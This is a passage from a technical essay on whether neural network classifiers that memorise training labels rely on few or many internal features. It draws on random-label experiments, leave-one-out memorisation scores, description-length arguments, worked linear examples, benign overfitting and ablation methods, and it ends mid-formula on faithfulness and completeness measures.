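# Whether a classifier relies on few or many internal features, and what this shows about memorisation

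## What internal features are and what it means to memorise

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or an email "spam" or "not spam". A neural network learns its rule from labelled examples, as an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Language models are classifiers too. Their input is a stretch of text, and their classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To get from input to answer, a neural network computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers have asked how many of them an answer depends on. They ask partly because the count might distinguish a network that has merely stored its training examples from one that has found a compact rule.

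*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows why such a test would be useful. The researchers trained a small version of Inception, an image network with about 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained one copy on the true labels and another on random labels, so that one frog might be labelled a ship and the next a horse. Both copies reached 100% accuracy on their training images. On 10,000 photographs that neither had seen, the first scored 85.75% and the second 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

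The two networks had the same architecture, number of parameters and training settings, so none of these explains the gap, and neither does training accuracy. The gap must come from differences in the parameter values, and hence in the intermediate numbers.

### Layers, units and directions

Each layer of a network takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (often one that turns negative values into zero). The layers between the input and the final class scores are the hidden layers, and each number in a hidden layer is the output of one unit, or neuron. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide the same small filter over the whole picture, which gives a grid of numbers with one entry per position. Researchers call this grid a feature map or channel, and usually count all of it as one unit.

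For an input x, a layer with m units gives an activation vector h(x) = (h₁(x), …, hₘ(x)). A direction is a weighted combination of the units. Pick weights v = (v₁, …, vₘ), and the value of the direction for x is

v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + vₘhₘ(x).

A single unit is the simplest direction: one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The network computes its answer from the last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, using only a linear map. Each class k has its own weights wₖ and constant bₖ, and its score is wₖ · h(x) + bₖ. The network answers with the class that scores highest. This final step is called the linear readout. In a small version of AlexNet, which Zhang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10, the penultimate layer has 192 units, so the answer for any photograph is computed from 192 numbers, ten sets of 192 weights and ten constants.

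A neural network without hidden layers is a linear classifier. Its features are given in advance (pixel values, word counts, measurements that somebody chose), and training sets only the readout, meaning the weights on those features. Even this simple model can store arbitrary labels. Suppose there are n training examples with d features each, arranged in a table X with n rows and d columns. Fitting the labels y exactly means finding weights w with Xw = y. Zhang and colleagues point out that if d is at least n and no row is a linear combination of the others, this equation has a solution for every y, including random labels. Memorising therefore does not require hidden layers. When a network does have them, training also shapes the features, so two networks can differ in their features as well as in their weights on them.

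A feature is a property of the input that a unit or direction responds to, such as fur or a wheel. The literature is looser with the word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of it for single neurons, for directions, for parts of a circuit, and for the elements of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a large learned dictionary. A common working assumption, set out in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), is that the activation vector is a sum of features:

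h(x) = a₁(x)φ₁ + a₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the direction that encodes the first feature, and a₁(x) is how strongly that feature is present in x. The formula can have more terms than the layer has units. If a layer encodes more features than it has units, their directions have to overlap, and researchers call this superposition.

### Three working definitions of memorisation

**Corrupted labels.** Zhang and colleagues replace each training label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random, then keep the labels fixed throughout training. At p = 1 the images carry no information about the labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising. With ten classes, about one in ten of the replaced labels is still correct by chance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, instead shuffle labels among the images, which keeps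 the number of examples per class unchanged.

The method is attractive because a network with 100% accuracy on random labels has certainly memorised them. But the method characterises a whole network in an artificial situation, and does not show which examples, if any, an ordinary network memorises when the labels are true.

A network that fits random labels is not necessarily a lookup table. Maennel and colleagues, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), showed that the parameters of such networks align with the main axes of variation in the images, and that this can make training on random labels a helpful first stage for a later task. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, varied the size of a randomly labelled training set and found that the network needed to see each image fewer times before fitting its label when the set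 was larger. For a set of n images, the number of times fell roughly as a + b/n, towards a limit of about 35 (about 10 with true labels). The same happened with images of random pixels, which have no edges or textures to share. If the network stored each image and label separately, this number should not depend on how many unrelated images were in the set. Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism, but the network does not seem to store each pair independently.

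**Leave-one-out memorisation.** The definition for single examples comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Let A be a training procedure, S a training set, and S₋ᵢ the same set without example i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Write M for the trained model. The memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ | M ∼ A(S)] − Pr[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ | M ∼ A(S₋ᵢ)].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. The first term is how often the model gets the example right when trained on it, and the second is how often it gets it right when trained without it. A typical photograph of a horse scores near 0, because the model can learn to classify it from the other horse photographs. With fully random labels and ten classes, the first term is about 1 and the second about 0.1, so every example scores about 0.9. Feldman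 treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy should therefore have an average score of about 0.24.

Estimating every score directly from the definition, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this by training 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and comparing, for each example, the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This still takes far more computation than most researchers have available. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) lists several proxies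 that require less, including how sharply the loss curves around an example and how easily an attacker can tell that the example was in the training set.

Feldman and Zhang found that the images with high scores include atypical images, ambiguous images and labelling errors. Feldman's theory explains why this mixture is hard to avoid. Suppose the training set contains a single photograph of an unusual kind of bird. Storing its label helps only if such birds also turn up among new inputs, and one example is not enough to determine whether they will. So a high score does not mean that the memorisation was useless, and "memorised" is not a synonym for "overfitted".

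A low score on Feldman's measure can also mislead. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, note that if one of two near-identical photographs is removed from the training set, the model still gets it right because it trained on the other. Both photographs therefore score low even if the model has memorised them. Their own measure attaches a second readout to the penultimate layer of a normally trained network and tests whether this readout can learn a random label for each training image. The two measures barely correlate across CIFAR-100 images (r = 0.08). Becker and colleagues conclude that Feldman's score really measures generalisation. A milder reading is that their measure tests whether the hidden layers keep enough detail to single out an image, while Feldman's tests whether the model's answer depended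 on having trained on it. If a memorised example is one the model gets right only because it trained on it, Feldman's measure is the closer fit, except when the training set contains near-duplicates.

Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its hidden layers, and repeated the 70% procedure, training only a new linear readout. The number of examples with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already trained on every label, so leaving an example out of the readout's training had little effect. Most of what the network had memorised was already in its features, which is a good reason to study hidden layers rather than readout weights alone.

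**Mislabelled examples.** A compromise that takes less compute is to corrupt a small share of the labels and treat those examples as the memorised ones. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) changes 10% of training labels to a random incorrect class. Suppose a frog is labelled "ship". A model trained without that example will nearly always predict "frog", so if the model trained on it predicts "ship", the example's leave-one-out score must be close to 1. One training run therefore gives thousands of known memorised examples, with the unchanged 90% of the training set as the comparison.

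The comparison group is not pure, because it includes unusual but correctly labelled examples that the network also had to memorise. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat some of their tests on atypical examples without adding label noise. To fit a mislabelled frog, the network has to override what it has learned from thousands of other frogs, whereas a strange but correctly labelled bird may not contradict anything it has learned. The two kinds of example may therefore not leave the same traces inside a network, and results from mislabelled data carry over to natural memorisation only if they do.

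### Compact encoding

The alternative to memorising is a compact encoding, in which a few shared features are enough to label many examples. CIFAR-10, for instance, has thousands of training photographs of aeroplanes. If one direction in a hidden layer takes high values for nearly all of them and low values for everything else, that direction is enough to label thousands of photographs, and it will probably work for new ones too. With random labels, the images contain no such direction, because those labelled "aeroplane" have only the label in common. Morcos and colleagues distinguish a "memorizing network" from a "structure-finding network", and expect the memorizing network to use more of its capacity because its solution takes longer to describe.

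Compactness here is about sharing between examples. It does not imply that few units are active, or that any single unit is indispensable.

### Few or many of what

Suppose the aeroplane direction puts equal weight on 100 units. Holding one of those units at a constant value removes about a hundredth of the signal and probably changes no answers, whereas removing the whole direction removes all of the signal. So the network relies on few things or many, depending on whether we count directions or units. Morcos and colleagues use "single direction" for both a unit and a combination of units, but the directions they remove one by one are individual units and feature maps.

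Nine directions in the penultimate layer are enough to determine every answer a ten-class network gives, whether it was trained on true labels or random ones. The readout picks the class with the largest of ten scores, which depends only on the nine differences between the first class's score and each of the others. Each difference is the value of one direction plus a constant, though each direction may draw on every unit in the layer.

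Researchers still disagree about which count is more natural, mostly in work on language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain that many researchers gave up on single neurons because one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Several groups have since argued for going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

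Even among researchers who count neurons, "few" can mean a small share or a small number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

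The other ambiguity is whether the count refers to the whole task or to one example. Morcos and colleagues remove growing sets of units and track accuracy over the entire training set. Maini and colleagues count the units they must remove to change the model's answer for a single training example. These counts can give opposite results. Imagine a network that stores 1,000 examples in 1,000 units, one unit each. The whole task depends on all 1,000 units, so removing half of them loses about half the answers, but each example depends on only one unit. Now imagine a network that has found a rule and spread each of its ten class directions over 100 units. The whole task depends on ten directions, but changing the answer for one aeroplane might require removing dozens of units. One study could therefore find that the memorising network relies on many units, another could find that it relies on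 very few, and both could be right.

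## Why memorising should take more features than learning a rule

A network that memorises arbitrary labels must store the information in them in its parameters, and arbitrary labels contain much more information than a rule. This is a reason to expect memorising to take more features, but it is hard to show that storing more information requires more features.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a sender has the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their labels, and a receiver has only the images. How many bits must the sender transmit for the receiver to write down every label? If the ten classes are equally common and the images give no help, each label costs log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, so the total is

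50,000 × log₂(10) ≈ 166,000 bits.

No other scheme encodes random labels more compactly. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves this by counting. Every possible labelling needs its own message, and there are not enough short messages for all of them. The chance that a random labelling has a message more than 21 bits shorter than 166,000 bits is less than one in a million.

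If a trained network gives the right label for every image, the sender can transmit its parameters instead of the labels. A network that fits 50,000 random labels must therefore hold about 166,000 bits about them, and 100,000 random labels would take twice as many. The length of a rule that labels every image correctly doesn't depend on the number of images, so if 20,000 bits are enough to write it down, they are enough for five million images too.

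Real rules make mistakes, and the sender has to pay for the corrections. The total is then

L(θ) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the parameters θ, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A label with probability 1 costs nothing and a label with probability ½ costs one bit. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

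L(θ) is the difficult term because, at 32 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits to send, about 200 times as many as sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier avoid this with a prequential code, which never transmits the parameters. The sender transmits a few labels directly, and both sides train the same network on them. The network's predictions then reduce the number of bits needed to send the next block of labels, both sides retrain, and the process repeats. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, the whole message took 45,300 bits, 27% of the number needed for random labels, using a network that reached 93% test accuracy. The rule must take fewer bits than that, since the 45,300 also include the bits needed to correct the errors of half-trained networks.

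*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a network has stored by taking the prequential length and subtracting the bits that the final network would still need for the training labels. Across 540 CIFAR-10 networks, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. Some of that correlation is built in, because each block is encoded before the network has trained on it, so poor generalisation makes the code longer. The proof that the difference bounds the network's description length also needs a condition that fails under strong memorisation. The result supports the link between bits and generalisation, but the measure does not count features.

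### From bits to features

Morcos and colleagues argue that if the longer description takes up more of the network's capacity, it should also involve more directions. Disturbing a random direction should then be more likely to damage something the network needs. This prediction motivated their experiments on removing units at random. The reasoning has two gaps.

One is that a network may use very little of its capacity, which Morcos and colleagues assume in a footnote does not happen. Rough arithmetic suggests that this assumption is unsafe. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for a family of small transformers fitting random labels. At those rates, the small Inception network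 that Zhang and colleagues trained, with 1.65 million parameters, could hold between 1.3 and 5.9 million bits. Random labels for CIFAR-10 would fill 3% to 13% of that. Inception is not a transformer, so its true capacity could be quite different, but a network with that much room could memorise all the labels and still leave most of its units idle.

The other gap is that a network may keep spare copies of the same information. Morcos and colleagues raise this when they discuss dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. A memorising network can become robust to dropout by holding the same information in several directions. Copies add almost nothing to the length of the description, because each can be described as a repeat of the first, but they multiply the number of units involved. They also make each unit less important, because removing one leaves the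 others in place. A network that has learned a rule can also keep copies.

An experiment on parameters shows how much the two counts can differ. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) started a network at random parameters and let training adjust only a limited set of numbers, each of which shifts all the parameters along a fixed random direction. A network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 of these numbers to reach 90% of normal accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24, the quantity of numbers needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. So the solution has a short description however large the network is, but each of the 750 numbers affects every unit.

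### How much width memorising needs

Attri and Guth directly tested the capacity part of the argument by examining how wide a network must be to fit a training set of a given size. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths, the widest 128 times as wide as the narrowest, on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had true labels, random labels, or images of random pixels. Training stopped at 100% training accuracy or after 100 passes through the data.

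On logarithmic axes, the width needed rose roughly in a straight line with the number of examples. The slopes depended on whether the batch size (the number of examples per parameter update) and the learning rate stayed fixed or grew with the training set:

| Training data | Slope, fixed settings | Slope, scaled settings |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | about 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
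| Random pixels | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

With a slope of 0.4, a network must be about three times as wide for 16 times as many examples. The number of parameters in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, so with a slope of 0.5, parameters would grow in proportion to examples. We would expect this if each parameter stored a fixed number of bits, and the slope for random labels is fairly close to 0.5.

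The slope for true labels fits the argument less well. If the network only had to store a rule, the width it needs should level off as the data grow, but it did not, and with scaled settings the ranges for true and random labels overlap. This is probably because reaching 100% training accuracy on real photographs requires fitting the odd and mislabelled ones too, so training on true labels already mixes learning a rule with memorisation. Each setting was also run only once, and the results don't distinguish networks that needed more training time from networks that were too small.

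Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks on each kind of data, from different random starting parameters, and compared their predictions on new images. With true labels, the networks mostly agreed. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on new images became more confident during training while disagreeing more. With random pixels, they disagreed about as much as if they had guessed independently. Networks that learn the rule end up with much the same function, but there are many ways to memorise, and the starting parameters affect which one a network ends up with. So there is no reason to expect two memorising networks to use the same features, or even the same number of them.

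The evidence that networks do not store examples independently was that the number of presentations per example followed a + b/n, falling as the training set grew. Attri and Guth found nearly the same b for all three kinds of data, between 72,000 and 78,000. At their fixed batch size of 108, that corresponds to about 700 parameter updates. One possible explanation is that every network goes through a start-up period once, and a larger training set spreads it over more examples. In that case the examples would share the start-up period without necessarily sharing any features.

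### A linear classifier that learns a rule and memorises

The features of a linear classifier are given, so every quantity in the argument can be worked out by hand. Take 100 training examples with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one signal coordinate, equal to its true label tᵢ, and 10,000 noise coordinates, independent random numbers with a total variance of 25 (0.0025 each). Ten of the training labels yᵢ are flipped, so yᵢ = −tᵢ for those ten examples and yᵢ = tᵢ for the other 90.

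Write a for the weight on the signal, u for the weights on the noise coordinates and zᵢ for the noise vector of example i. An exact fit requires

a·tᵢ + u · zᵢ = yᵢ for every i.

With 10,001 weights and 100 equations, there are infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit.

Each noise vector has a squared length of about 25, while the product of two different noise vectors is typically about 0.25, so they are almost orthogonal. Treat them as exactly orthogonal. The smallest u is a combination of the training examples' noise vectors, u = Σ cᵢzᵢ, because any other component would add to the norm without changing a training output. Then u · zᵢ = 25cᵢ, and the exact fit requires cᵢ = (yᵢ − a·tᵢ)/25. The noise has to supply 1 − a for each of the 90 ordinary examples and 1 + a, in the opposite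 direction to the signal, for each of the ten flipped ones. The sum of squared weights is therefore

a² + [90(1 − a)² + 10(1 + a)²]/25.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 25a = 90(1 − a) − 10(1 + a) = 80 − 100a, so

a = (100 − 20)/(100 + 25) = 0.64.

The squared weight is 0.64² ≈ 0.41 on the signal and 38.56/25 ≈ 1.54 on the noise. About 79% of the squared weight is therefore on coordinates unrelated to the true label, and the ten flipped examples account for about 70% of that.

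Now delete one set of coordinates or the other by setting it to zero, and score new examples against their true labels.

| Coordinates kept | Training labels fitted | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | about 100% |
| Signal only | 90% | 100% |
| Noise only | 100% | 50% |

With only the signal, the output is 0.64tᵢ, which has the sign of the true label, so the classifier gets the training label wrong only on the ten flipped examples. With only the noise, the output is 0.36yᵢ for ordinary examples and 1.64yᵢ for flipped ones. Both have the sign of the training label, so the classifier still fits all 100. On a new example, the noise contributes a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is too small to change the sign of a 0.64 signal and can't predict the label on its own.

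The classifier has therefore learned the rule and also memorised the whole training set, including the 90 examples for which the rule was enough. A researcher who measured only training accuracy in an ablation study would conclude that the signal coordinate does not matter.

Bombari and Mondelli (2024) ran a similar experiment with real images in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*. They added a border of random noise to each training image, trained models on the results, then showed the models only the border, with the image blanked out. The models could recover training labels from the noise. Bombari and Mondelli also prove, for two simplified kinds of network, that this effect weakens as generalisation improves.

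The number of features used to memorise a single flipped example depends on whether we count units or directions. Each memorised label relies on one direction, which is spread across 10,000 coordinates. Deleting the direction zᵢ loses the flipped label of example i but does not affect the other 99. No individual noise coordinate matters. You could delete a random half of them and the classifier would still fit every label, because a flipped label survives as long as more than about 39% remain (the point where 1.64 times the share kept exceeds 0.64).

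### Sparse and dense solutions

The minimum-norm fit gives some weight to all 10,001 coordinates, however many labels are wrong. With no flipped labels, the signal weight would be 100/125 = 0.8, and 20% of the squared weight would be on noise. With 50 flipped labels, the signal weight would be zero, and all of the squared weight would be on noise. So the amount of memorising affects how much weight the classifier puts on noise, but not how many coordinates it uses.

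This comes from measuring size by squared weights, as the L2 norm does. Splitting a weight of 1 equally across ten identical coordinates reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1, so an L2 penalty favours spreading. The L1 norm adds up absolute values, which the same split leaves at 1, so an L1 penalty does not favour spreading. Minimising the L1 norm tends to set most weights to exactly zero.

In the example with no flipped labels, the minimum-L1 exact fit has one non-zero weight, equal to 1, on the signal. If that weight were lowered by δ, noise coordinates would have to make up the difference. Averaged over the training examples, each noise coordinate agrees with the true label by at most about 0.02, so the replacement weights would have to add up to at least 50δ.

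If one label is flipped, the signal alone can no longer satisfy all 100 equations, and an exact fit takes 100 non-zero weights. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (2021) proves a general version: when the labels are noisy, the minimum-L1 fit almost surely has as many non-zero weights as there are training examples. So under L1, memorising takes more features than the rule, which needs only one, as the description-length intuition suggests. But the count goes from 1 to 100 at the first wrong label and stays there, so it does not measure how much the classifier has memorised.

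The sparser solution does not necessarily predict better, either. *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (2021) finds that when all d features have equal variance, the prediction error of the minimum-L1 fit to n examples is of order σ²/log(d/n), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For the minimum-L2 fit, label noise contributes an error of order σ²n/d. With 100 times as many features as examples, and ignoring constants, these are roughly 0.22σ² for L1 and 0.01σ² for L2. The L2 fit spreads the label noise over thousands of weights, while the L1 fit concentrates it in n weights. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* shows that L1 can do far worse than L2 even when the true rule uses only a few features.

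A drawback of L2 is that the minimum-L2 fit spreads the true signal over irrelevant features, just as it spreads the noise. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) calls this signal "bleed". In the example, a tenth of the labels are wrong, so the best signal weight for predicting them is 0.8. The fitted weight is only 0.64 because the remaining 0.16 has leaked into the noise coordinates.

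### When fitting noise is harmless

Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. The example comes close to this, because the exact fit adds only about 0.03 to the squared error of 0.36 that the flipped labels make unavoidable for any classifier.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this happens for the minimum-norm fit. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its main axes. After setting aside the k largest, define two versions of the effective number of directions left:

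rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)²/Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ².

If all the remaining variances are equal, both simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant multiple of n. Up to constant factors, fitting the label noise then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the prediction error. The first term is small if there are few important directions compared with the number of examples, and the second if there are many unimportant ones in which to hide the noise. A further condition, that r₀/n is small, ensures that the signal survives. In the example k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so both terms are 0.01, while r₀ = 26 against n = 100.

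The conditions would fail, for example, if each noise coordinate had a variance of 1, the same as the signal, for a total noise variance of 10,000. The signal weight would then fall to 80/10,100, or about 0.008. The classifier would still fit every training label, but it would get only about 53% of new examples right, because nearly all the weight that belonged on the signal would be spread across the noise coordinates.

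Having too few noise coordinates is also harmful. With 99, the classifier would have exactly 100 weights for 100 equations, and only one exact fit. The noise vectors would no longer be nearly orthogonal, so storing one flipped label would change the outputs for other examples. *Memorizing without overfitting* (Rocks and Mehta, 2020) shows that the test error of linear regression diverges when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, then falls as parameters are added.

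*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether the minimum-L1 fit is benign can change when the inputs are not Gaussian. The L1 results above therefore need checking before they are applied to a network's hidden layers.

Memorising with many features is generally harmless, at least in linear models. Memorising does harm when the classifier has too few spare directions, or when the noise is strong enough to drown out the signal.

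### Fitting a minority with noise features

The same arithmetic applies if the labels are all correct and the "signal" coordinate records the background of a bird photograph, which matches the type of bird in 90 cases out of 100. The ten "flipped" examples are now waterbirds photographed on land, or landbirds on water. The minimum-norm fit still uses the background for the majority and memorises the minority through the noise. It gets every training example right but almost every new minority example wrong.

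Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analyse this situation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), using a third kind of coordinate, a core feature that gives the true label with some noise. They count a training example as memorised if the coefficient on its noise vector, cᵢ above, exceeds a threshold. A classifier that relies on the background has to memorise only the minority, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example for which that feature is misleading, which is a constant share of the training set. Memorising adds to the norm, so if the minority is small enough, the minimum-norm solution uses the background.

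The effect appears when we add to the worked example a core feature equal to the label plus noise of variance 1. Minimising again gives weights of about 0.46 on the background and 0.28 on the core feature, and the classifier misclassifies about three in four new minority examples. A classifier using the core feature alone would misclassify only 16% of them.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much rarer among men. The narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. The widest networks had no training error and a lower average error, but their error on the worst group was above 60%. Giving the minority more weight in training did not fix this, because a network that already fits every example has no errors left to reweight. Discarding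 most of the majority to leave groups of equal size worked better, and a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

A compact rule that uses few features is not necessarily a good one. The minimum-norm solution memorises as little as possible, and in this case it does so by relying on the wrong feature.

### When memorising improves predictions

In benign overfitting, memorising does little harm. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, ask when the best possible predictor has to memorise and when it must not. They study linear regression with at least as many features as examples, and draw the true weights from a known prior distribution. In their setting, a model memorises if its training error is well below the noise variance σ², which means it has fitted some of the noise.

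Two properties of the prior set the thresholds. V is the average squared size of the noise-free outputs. J, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the prior concentrates those outputs, and 1/J is never larger than V. Cheng and Barber prove that the training error of the best predictor lies between

σ⁴/(V + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/J + σ²).

If σ² is far below 1/J, the upper limit is a small fraction of σ², so the best predictor must fit most of the noise. If σ² is far above V, the lower limit is close to σ², so the best predictor must fit very little of the noise. In between, the share of the noise it should fit can go up and down as the noise increases.

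If the prior is flat, so that every feature is equally likely to matter, and there are twice as many features as examples, then V is about 1 and 1/J is about 0.5. At a noise variance of 0.1, the best predictor has a training error of at most 0.017, about a sixth of the noise variance. No small set of features accounts for the outputs, so a model that doesn't fit the training data closely loses signal along with the noise. Feldman's argument for memorising rare kinds of example is similar.

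With a prior concentrated on a few features, 1/J is close to zero, and memorising is necessary only when there is almost no noise. If the true weights all lie in a known set of features, with one feature for every ten examples, the best predictor leaves about 90% of a small noise variance unfitted. The worked example is an extreme case, because a single coordinate determines the true label. Anyone who knew this would put all the weight on that coordinate and accept ten training errors. The minimum-norm fit does not use this information and memorises all 100 examples, which raises the squared error by 0.03.

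## How to measure whether a classifier relies on few features or many

In the linear example, the noise coordinates alone were enough to fit every training label, so fitting the labels did not require the signal coordinate. Researchers test whether a neural network needs a feature by removing it, and whether a few features are enough by removing all the others. Training a small classifier on a layer's activations is a weaker test, because it shows whether the information is present but not whether the network uses it. These tests can give different counts of features, even for very simple networks.

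### Three networks with the same answers

Take a layer of five units and two equally common classes, t = +1 and t = −1. The network adds up the five units and answers with the sign of the total, or guesses if the total is zero. There are several ways to get every answer right:

- **One unit.** Unit 1 equals t and the others are always 0.
- **Five copies.** Every unit equals t/5.
- **Five specialists.** The inputs fall into five equal groups. Each unit equals t for its own group and 0 for all other inputs.

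The total is t in every case, so the three networks give identical answers. The table shows what happens when we ablate units by setting them to zero.

| Measure | One unit | Five copies | Five specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of accuracy from removing one unit | 50 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Fewest units whose removal leaves only guessing | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest units that are enough for full accuracy | 1 | 1 | 5 |
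| Accuracy of a probe on the best single unit | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The network with five copies relies on no units, one unit or five, depending on the row. If we count directions instead of units, all three networks rely on one, the sum of the five units, because removing it makes every total zero.

### Removing units

To ablate a set S of units, a researcher fixes each of them at a constant and runs the later layers as usual. The damage is

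D(S) = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy with S ablated.

Ablating a direction v of length 1 changes only the part of the activation vector that lies along v, replacing its value with a constant c:

h′(x) = h(x) − (v · h(x))v + cv.

The simplest procedure is single ablation, which removes one unit at a time. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied it to an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Because the average over all classes barely reflects these losses, Zhou and colleagues also record each unit's largest drop on any one class, which exceeded 10 points for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer.

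Cumulative ablation removes more and more units and plots accuracy against the number removed. Morcos and colleagues average the curves from ten random orders of removal. The area under the curve summarises the curve in one number, which is lower when accuracy falls sooner.

The averaged curve does not always show whether a network relies on few units or many. In the one-unit network, removing k of the five units at random removes the vital one with probability k/5, so average accuracy is (100 − 10k)%. In the network of specialists, removing k units makes the network guess on k/5 of the inputs, so accuracy is also (100 − 10k)%. The two curves are identical, with an area of 75%, although one network relies on a single unit and the other on all five. Plotting each removal order separately would distinguish them, because the one-unit network's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in a single step,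 while the specialists' accuracy falls by 10 percentage points with each removal.

We also learn little about other directions by removing individual units. To test those directions, Morcos and colleagues add random noise to every unit at once, scaled to how much each unit normally varies, and increase it until accuracy falls.

Ranked ablation removes the most important units first. It can find a small set of essential units that random removal would usually miss until late, but the result depends on the ranking. A layer of 512 units has about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets of ten, too many to test. Zhou and colleagues use a greedy search, removing at each step the unit whose loss most reduces accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units chosen this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random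 made almost no difference.

A greedy search can fail when units are copies of each other. If the five-copy layer also had a hundred idle units, removing any one unit would leave accuracy at 100%, so the search could not distinguish a copy from an idle unit. Ranking units by how much the score changes when each is removed would help, because each copy contributes a fifth of the total. It would not help if the next layer used only the value furthest from zero instead of the sum, because removing one copy would then leave the score unchanged.

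### How copies hide reliance

Suppose a network stores each training label in c randomly chosen units, any one of which is enough to recover the label. If a share f of all units is removed, the network loses a label only if all c copies are removed, which happens with probability about f^c. Removing half the units therefore loses half the labels if each has one copy, but only about 3% if each has five. At that level of removal, the network with five copies looks as robust as one that has learned a rule, but it loses about 59% of the labels when 90% of the units are removed.

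Morcos and colleagues expect a memorising network trained with dropout to make only as many copies as it needs to keep working when dropout switches off a share of its units. A test that removes no more than this share would miss the network's reliance on few features, so the curve has to continue well past it. Researchers can also remove all the copies at once, by removing similar units together or by removing the direction they share.

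### Keeping only a few units or directions

A sufficiency test ablates everything outside a chosen set K. Arora and colleagues combine it with a test of necessity. Let m be any measure of performance, with m(K) its value when only K is intact, m(all) its value in the whole network and m(none) its value when every unit is ablated. Then

faithfulness(K) = [m(K) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness(K) = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)],

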